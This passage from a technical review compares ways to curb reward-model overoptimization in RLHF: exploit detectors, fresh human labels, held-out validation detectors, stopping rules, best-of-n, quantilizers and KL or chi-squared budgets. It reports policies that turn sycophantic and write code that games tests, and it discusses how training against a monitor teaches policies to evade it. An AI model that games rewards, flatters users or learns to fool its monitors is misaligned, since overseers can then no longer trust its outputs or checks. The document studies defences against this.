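The researchers compared this method with Adv-RM and with a reward model retrained on their own attacker's outputs. The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy. Sycophancy is how often the policy gave in when a user disagreed, and code gaming is the share of programs that exploited the tests instead of solving the problem.

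| Training | Sycophancy | Answer length (tokens) | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary PPO | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the attacker's outputs | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Frozen detector | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

Beigi and colleagues attribute Adv-RM's weaker results to biases that its two reward models share. They say the detector outperformed retraining because a retrained reward model is a one-time fix, whereas the detector acts throughout training. But both stay fixed while the policy trains, so a policy could learn to get around either. The detector may instead have done better because it was trained against an attacker that kept adapting to it.

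Even so, code gaming was nearly five times as common as before reinforcement learning. The detector's performance also depended on which exploits it was trained on. Detectors trained on sycophancy or answer length had an AUROC of only 55–58% on code gaming, compared with 84% for one trained on code gaming.

This method finds likely exploits without asking people to label them. It picks out outputs that the reward model scores above the answer people preferred, and whose features differ from the rejected answer's in a different direction than the preferred answer's do. The researchers acknowledge that this method, too, may miss some failures, namely those that differ in the same direction as the preferred answer or that come from mistakes in the preference data.

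### Fresh labels on the policy's own outputs

People can label the current policy's outputs without relying on a second model to recognize failures. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) updated its reward models and policies about once a week, using new comparisons from crowdworkers who talked to the latest models. The crowdworkers rated the resulting models significantly better.

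Simulated labels make it easier to measure how much overoptimization this removes. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human raters. Each round added labels for answers to 1,000 prompts. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats, but by the fourth it stayed positive even at high divergences. The gap between proxy and gold rewards narrowed with each round, though most methods gained little after the third. Some overoptimization remained in every design.

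Training each new reward model on the pooled comparisons from all rounds worked best. Reward models trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than those from the first round, so the improvement did not come only from more data. Averaging the scores of reward models from different rounds was not clearly better than using the newest one.

Results also depended on which policy each round started from. Restarting from the initial policy was the most reliable choice, because policies that had already overoptimized often failed to recover, even with a better reward model. A developer who waits for clear damage before collecting new labels may therefore have to discard the policy as well as the reward model.

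A few rounds may not close the gap, because making joint failures rarer protects only to a limited extent. Even if each round removed nine-tenths of the remaining joint failures, the Δ/β at which the rest become the majority would rise by only 2.3 per round.

Labels are scarce, so several methods use uncertainty to decide what to label. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) samples 16 answers to each prompt and requests a label for the pair on which 100 small scoring networks disagree most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, its 9-billion-parameter policy matched one trained on 200,000 labels for the initial policy's answers. Both the labels and the evaluation came from the same simulated rater, so the experiment doesn't show that the method learns people's preferences faster. Earlier versions of this kind of training collapsed after a while despite fresh labels,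 and the researchers prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every training signal.

Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, go further and ask raters to label only the prompts on which their reward models disagree about the best answer. For other prompts, the policy trains on labels from the ensemble, which are never used to train the reward models. This requires fewer labels from raters, but if all the reward models rank the same overrated answer first, no rater sees it and the policy is trained on the mistaken label. A developer could guard against this by also having raters label a random sample of outputs.

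### Keeping a detector out of training

A developer can leave one detector out of the penalty and use it as a check. Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized policies against only one of them. The two models' scores agreed fairly well for about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model being optimized against gave higher average scores than the other, a warning that the policy was exploiting errors specific to that model.

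The blog post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* uses a calculation to illustrate the advantage of keeping a detector for validation. Suppose 10% of a developer's training methods produce a good model, and a test passes 90% of good models and 10% of bad ones. If the developer tries methods at random and tests only the finished models, 9% of all models are good and pass, and another 9% are bad and pass, so a model that passes is good half the time. If training instead penalizes failing the test, and bad models can easily learn to pass it, the chance that a passing model is good stays near 10%. More generally, training against a monitor can make it less informative about the behaviour it is meant to detect.

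The benefit depends on how many methods work and how well the check separates good models from bad ones. If only 1% of methods work and good models are just twice as likely to pass as bad ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being good. Trying more methods also helps less if they tend to succeed or fail together. A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that some measures are more useful in training and others in reserve, so holding every detector back isn't necessarily best. A penalty that removes common, obvious failures may help more than one extra check.

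A reserved detector also has to make different mistakes from the one used in training. Bai and colleagues trained their two reward models on different halves of the same dataset, so both could have learned the same errors from the raters. In experiments by Wong, Engels and Nanda, judges that were not used in training still became much less accurate on the trained policy's outputs.

Using the reserved detector to make decisions also applies some optimization pressure, though far less than training does. Picking the best of 20 saved versions of a policy is best-of-20 selection, which for single outputs corresponds to at most 2.05 nats. The pressure grows if the developer repeatedly changes the training method in response to the results. If the outputs the detector flags go into the next round's training data, later policies learn to avoid those particular failures, so the developer needs a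 new check to find the remaining ones.

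## Limiting how hard the reward is optimized, compared with hardening the detector

A detector removes some of the bad outputs that would otherwise score well. A developer can also limit how far the policy moves towards any output, good or bad. This works even if nobody can locate the reward model's errors, so it also covers errors shared by every reward model in an ensemble and errors that don't show up in a network's features. But it also holds back outputs that deserve their high scores.

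### Stopping early

The simplest limit is to stop training before the true reward starts to fall, but the developer can't see the true reward. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derived a stopping rule that needs only an upper bound on how much the proxy reward differs from the true one. They worked with small artificial worlds, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. In these worlds, a policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each state. The average reward is a linear function of that point, so every reward function has a direction in which it rises fastest. The angle between two reward functions' directions measures how much they differ.

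Training first moves straight in the proxy's direction, and any true reward less than 90° away rises as well. Eventually the policy reaches an edge of the possible policies, for example because it already never takes some action, and has to slide along the edge at an angle φ to the proxy's direction. If the true reward's direction is up to θ from the proxy's, it may be as much as φ + θ from the direction of travel. Above 90°, the true reward falls. The proxy's gain per unit of movement is proportional to cos φ, so the rule is to stop as soon as

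cos φ < sin θ

With θ = 30°, training stops once a step raises the proxy reward by less than 50% of what a step of the same size in the proxy's own direction would. With θ = 10°, the threshold is 17%.

Without the stopping rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 experiments. With the rule, this never happened, but the rule lost 10–44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops training as soon as any true reward within angle θ of the proxy could fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. If the developer underestimates θ, the policy can do as badly as it would without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements. For a language model, it would probably be easier to have people rate the current policy's outputs and stop training when the ratings stop improving.

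### Choosing a small n

Best-of-n sampling can't produce any output more than n times as often as the reference policy, because it draws only n samples. The choice of n therefore limits how hard the reward is optimized. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which optimizing an imperfect proxy harder must eventually lower the true reward. It also proposes HedgeTune, a method that looks for the best setting, and reports that HedgeTune clearly outperformed standard best-of-n with little extra computation.

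The best n depends on how good the highest-scoring outputs really are. Suppose an output's true reward equals its proxy percentile, from 0 to 1, except that the top 1% of outputs are worth 0. The average true reward of best-of-n is then

n/(n + 1) · 0.99^(n + 1)

This is 0.49 at n = 1, peaks at 0.81 at n = 9 or 10, and falls to 0.36 at n = 100. A developer who rates 100 random outputs to find the peak can expect only one from the top 1%, so setting even this limit well requires some knowledge of the errors.

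*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) bounds the damage using only the reward model's typical error on reference outputs. If its root-mean-square error there is e, the mean squared error on the selected outputs is at most n·e², because selecting the best of n samples makes no output more than n times as likely. The average error is therefore at most √n · e. With e = 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the bound is 0.1 at n = 100 and covers the entire scale at n = 10,000. Huang and colleagues also prove that the loss does grow at about this rate for some reward models. Raising n helps a developer find excellent answers but also increases the risk of errors, and the developer can't adjust these effects separately by changing n.

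### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a limit with a simpler guarantee. A *quantilizer* ranks the reference policy's outputs by proxy reward and picks one at random from the top fraction q. When q = 1, it behaves like the reference policy, and as q shrinks, it approaches ordinary maximization.

An output in the top fraction has probability π_ref(y)/q, and all other outputs have probability zero. Therefore

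π_q(y) ≤ π_ref(y)/q for every output y

Multiplying both sides by any cost c(y) that is never negative, and adding over all outputs, gives

E_q[c] ≤ E_ref[c]/q

A 0.01-quantilizer thus does at most 100 times as much harm, on average, as the reference policy, even if nobody thought to measure that harm. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, adds that quantilization is optimal among strategies with this kind of limit. This is because it gives the highest-scoring outputs as much probability as the cap allows until no probability is left.

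Best-of-100 has the same cap as the 0.01-quantilizer but reaches it only for the highest score. About 37% of its choices fall outside the top 1%. If scores are normally distributed, its choices average 2.51 SDs above the mean, compared with 2.67 for the quantilizer. The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* treats best-of-n as a simple way to build a quantilizer.

The guarantee holds only if the reward model's errors can't cancel out. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) extends it to cases where the reward model also underrates some outputs. Suppose the model underrates 99% of the reference policy's outputs by 1 point and overrates the other 1% by 99 points. The average error is zero, but if the overrated outputs also score highest, a 0.01-quantilizer produces only those, and its true reward is 99 points below its proxy reward. If errors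 can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only imitating the reference policy has a guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks where maximizing the proxy reward led to bad behaviour. One was a pinball game where a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Networks that imitated only the highest-scoring human attempts achieved more true reward than the maximizers in all three tasks. Compared with imitating every attempt, quantilization was clearly better in only one task and somewhat worse in the other two, including pinball, the only task where the guarantee applied. The networks only approximated a quantilizer, and the top 1% of the 380 recorded pinball games is about four games. Both facts may partly explain the result.

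### Ratio, chi-squared and KL budgets

A quantilizer caps the ratio w(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y) separately for every output. Other limits apply to an average over the policy's outputs, so a policy can greatly exceed the average on a few outputs by staying close to the reference on the rest. Two such averages are

- KL divergence: E_π[log w]
- chi-squared divergence: E_π[w] − 1

A 0.01-quantilizer has w = 100 for everything it writes, so its KL divergence is log 100, or 4.6 nats, and its chi-squared divergence is 99. (Huang and colleagues define the latter with a factor of ½, which makes it 49.5.)

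Suppose joint failures have a probability of ε = 1/1,000,000 under the reference policy, and let p be the largest share of outputs they could reach under each limit. With the quantilizer's cap, p is at most 100ε, or 0.01%. Under an average limit, the cheapest way to reach p is to raise all joint failures by one factor and lower everything else by another. With a chi-squared budget of 99, this requires

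(p − ε)² / (ε(1 − ε)) ≤ 99

which allows p to be about 1%. With a KL budget of 4.6 nats, it requires

p · log(p/ε) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − ε)) ≤ 4.6

which allows about 38%. In a million answers, the worst cases are 100, 10,000 and 380,000 joint failures, although the quantilizer uses up all three budgets exactly.

The difference comes from the logarithm in KL divergence. A policy that writes joint failures 38% of the time has made them 380,000 times as common, but each one counts as only 12.8 in the average that defines KL divergence, compared with 380,000 in the chi-squared average. These figures are worst cases, in which joint failures have the highest penalized rewards and the optimizer finds them. If many good answers score equally well, joint failures make up a much smaller share of the policy's outputs.

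Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use chi-squared divergence to guarantee a minimum true reward. Measure both rewards in SDs from their averages under the reference policy, and let ρ be their correlation there. The proxy then equals ρ times the true reward plus an error that has variance 1 − ρ² and is uncorrelated with the true reward. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, no policy can raise the average error by more than √((1 − ρ²) · χ²), so

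true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)) / ρ

The table applies this bound to best-of-n with a correlation of 0.8 and normally distributed proxy scores. The last column shows the actual gain if the true reward and the proxy are jointly normal.

| n | Proxy gain (SDs) | Chi-squared divergence | Guaranteed true gain | True gain in the normal case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
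| 5 | 1.16 | 1.78 | 0.45 | 0.93 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 7.26 | 0.19 | 1.41 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 49.3 | −2.13 | 2.01 |

The guarantee is strongest around n = 5 and disappears after n = 21. Stopping at n = 5 would be safe for any error distribution with the given correlation, but in the normal case the developer would miss more than half of the gain available at n = 100.

Laidlaw and colleagues also trained a language model with a KL penalty and with a chi-squared penalty, treating a larger reward model's score as the true reward. The score was 16.37 for the reference policy and fell to 9.16 after training without a penalty. It reached 16.81 with the best KL penalty and 16.94 with the best chi-squared penalty, and varied less between runs with chi-squared (SD 0.07) than with KL (SD 0.27). Using either penalty therefore mattered far more than the choice between them, at least when the coefficients were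 chosen using the true reward.

A limit on each step can fail when a policy acts many times. If a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses each of three successive actions, a particular sequence can become a million times as likely. MIRI mentions repeated games as a weakness of quantilizers. In a simulation of insulin dosing, Laidlaw and colleagues found that a policy could keep every dose close to the reference while pushing patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Limiting the distribution of states and doses the policy reached worked much better. For a language model that writes a single answer, the equivalent is to limit the probability of the whole answer.

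### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL limit fails more completely if the proxy reward is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that policies can then have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

Suppose the proxy reward of a reference policy's output exceeds a large number t with probability 1/t³. A new policy copies the reference, except that a fraction 10/t of its outputs have rewards above t, which raises the average proxy reward by at least about 10. With t = 1,000, that fraction is 1%, and the KL divergence from the reference is 0.15 nats. With t = 1,000,000, the KL divergence is 0.0003 nats. If the probability were e^(−t) instead of 1/t³, the KL divergence would be about 10 nats at either value of t.

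If the true reward is light-tailed, such a small change in the policy barely affects it, so nearly all of the extra proxy reward is error. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

A chi-squared budget excludes this example, because the policy with t = 1,000 has a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000. The budget would fail only with even heavier tails, for which the variance of the reward is infinite. A quantilizer's cap still limits the harm as long as the reference policy's average harm is finite, but the quantilizer may not improve on the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, selecting for ever higher scores eventually yields outputs no better than the reference policy's, because an extremely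 high score is then almost always due to an extreme error.

Real reward models seem to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores a 7-billion-parameter reward model gave to 16,000 outputs from a Llama chat model were approximately normal, though its scores for random tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for high-scoring token sequences. Writing the best one 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02, whereas heavy tails would allow a large increase in reward for a small divergence. A better search might have found more extreme scores, but the evidence so far suggests that this failure is uncommon. A developer can also rule it out by capping the reward, but the capped reward ignores real differences between outputs above the cap.

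Light-tailed errors alone don't make optimization safe. If the errors are also independent of the true reward, weakening the KL penalty can raise the true reward without limit. But Gao, Schulman and Hilton found overoptimization anyway, and Kwa and colleagues think this is because the errors are related to the true reward. Even an unbiased reward model can fail this way. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, true rewards are normal with an SD of 1. The proxy is exact for outputs whose true reward is more than 1 SD from the mean, but has errors with an SD of 2 for outputs closer to the mean. The highest scores come mostly from large errors on outputs near the mean, so the average true reward stays below 1 however high the score.

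### Whether limits are too conservative

With best-of-n, drawing more samples always means optimizing harder. Huang and colleagues separate the two with a method that samples from the best policy under a chi-squared penalty. That policy multiplies an output's reference probability by

max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β)

where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The multiplier grows in proportion to the reward above λ, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. The method estimates λ from N samples, then accepts or rejects samples at random so that the accepted ones follow this distribution. The coefficient β sets the limit, and extra samples only make the approximation better, so the guaranteed minimum true reward doesn't fall as N grows.

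The table shows how much each method changed a small language model's accuracy on GSM8K school math problems, compared with answering once. Both methods could use up to 8,192 samples.

| Reward model | Best-of-n | Chi-squared limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| 2 billion parameters | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| 3 billion parameters | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| 7 billion parameters | +13.1% | +12.4% |

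The limit prevented real damage with the weakest reward model but made little difference with the strongest. Huang and colleagues chose the best β in each case, and many of their differences across tasks are not statistically significant. They suspect that tasks with only right and wrong answers suit best-of-n unusually well.

Yu and colleagues, one of whom helped develop that method, call it "overly conservative in practice". They object that it holds back all unfamiliar outputs equally, whether or not the reward model is wrong about them. Their main experiments don't test this directly, because they compare their own "caution" penalty with plain best-of-n and not with the chi-squared limit. The penalty did raise accuracy on GSM8K above what any choice of n gave without it, so it can achieve something that limiting n cannot. But even with the penalty, accuracy on BigBench-Hard fell as n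 grew, so a developer would have needed a limit as well.

The objection is strongest for tasks that the reference policy almost never does well. If one reference output in a million is excellent, a 0.01-quantilizer can produce such outputs at most 0.01% of the time, the same cap that applies to joint failures. A hundredfold cap would also have prevented most of the improvement in the model that learned to draw by writing code. Training with an accurate detector instead of a cap can make the excellent outputs common and leave the bad ones rare, but if the detector is inaccurate, training can make the failures it misses just as common.

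Limiting optimization also depends on having a safe reference policy. If the reference policy does something harmful in 1% of its outputs, a 0.01-quantilizer could do it every time. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that quantilization offers little advantage over the model it starts from, because whatever makes the quantilizer more capable also makes it more dangerous. One reader replied that the method is meant to be safer than ordinary optimization, not safer than the reference policy. The post also points out that quantilization takes a lot of computation for what it achieves. Halving q roughly doubles the number of samples needed but adds only 0.69 nats of optimization.

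### *Pessimism's Paradox*

Another objection is that keeping a policy close to its reference early in training can lead it to exploit a reward model more later. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report this effect in *Pessimism's Paradox*. They first trained a 14-billion-parameter model on fixed preference data with β set to 0.31, 1.00 or 2.38, where a higher β keeps the policy closer to the reference. They then trained each version on the average score of three reward models while measuring its accuracy on GSM8K. Their measure of damage rose with β, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

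The experiment doesn't support the conclusion. It had only three conditions, and the paper gives no error bars. Three unrelated numbers come out in rising order one time in six, so a perfect rank correlation is weak evidence, although the paper reports it as significant at p < 0.05. The weight on the second stage's drift penalty also rose with β, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a cautious start from that of the later penalty.

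The measure of damage is also fragile. It divides the proxy reward and the accuracy by their starting values, subtracts the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio, and adds up only the positive differences. For the lowest β, the difference reached about −3 million, which suggests that one of the starting values was close to zero. The difference was mostly negative, so the proxy reward had usually risen less than accuracy relative to their starting values, the opposite of what reward hacking would produce.

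Sahoo and colleagues also have little support for their proposed mechanism, which is that a high β makes the policy's outputs less varied and so makes the reward models easier to exploit. The three policies had almost the same entropy before the second stage (0.81–0.82), and the most cautious policy's entropy rose slightly during it. In the appendix, they set out to prove that entropy falls as β rises but derive the opposite. Even a sound version of the experiment would mainly show that a cautious first stage doesn't replace a limit during the second, not that such a limit fails.

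### Using a detector and a limit together

A developer doesn't have to choose between the two. A detector lowers the probability of joint failures under the reference policy, and a limit caps how much optimization can multiply that probability. If one reference output in 1,000 is bad but overrated and the detector misses a fraction m of these, a quantilizer's share of joint failures is at most

m / (1,000q)

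The next table gives the worst cases for different detectors under each limit.

| Limit | No detector | Misses one in 1,000 | Misses one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 10% | 0.01% | 0.00001% |
| Chi-squared budget of 99 | 32% | 1% | 0.03% |
| KL budget of 4.6 nats | 75% | 38% | 25% |

How much a better detector helps depends on how optimization is limited. With a quantilizer, cutting the detector's misses to a tenth also cuts the worst case to a tenth. With a chi-squared budget, the same improvement cuts the worst case to about a third. With a KL budget, even a thousandfold improvement leaves the worst case at 25%. A developer who relies on a KL budget therefore has much less reason to trust a detector's good test results.

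A better detector also makes it safe to use a looser limit. In the best-of-n example, the best n is about 31 if the worthless outputs at the top make up one in 1,000 of all outputs instead of 1%, and about 1,000 if a detector reduces them to one in a million. In experiments, Coste and colleagues could use a much smaller KL coefficient when they penalized disagreement, and training with Adv-RM's hardened reward model stayed useful for longer.

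A ratio cap also makes a detector's accuracy on ordinary outputs informative again, because it limits how much training can multiply the detector's misses. With a 0.01-quantilizer, joint failures stay below 1% of outputs if they are rarer than one in 10,000 under the reference policy. A developer could check this with 95% confidence by drawing about 30,000 reference outputs and confirming that none is a joint failure. People would have to rate only about 300 of them, because the quantilizer can select only outputs in the top 1% by penalized reward.

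The cap has to apply relative to the original reference policy. If a developer trains in rounds and each round allows an output's probability to rise a hundredfold over the latest policy, three rounds allow a millionfold rise. An output that the original policy produced once in a million times could then become the trained policy's usual answer.
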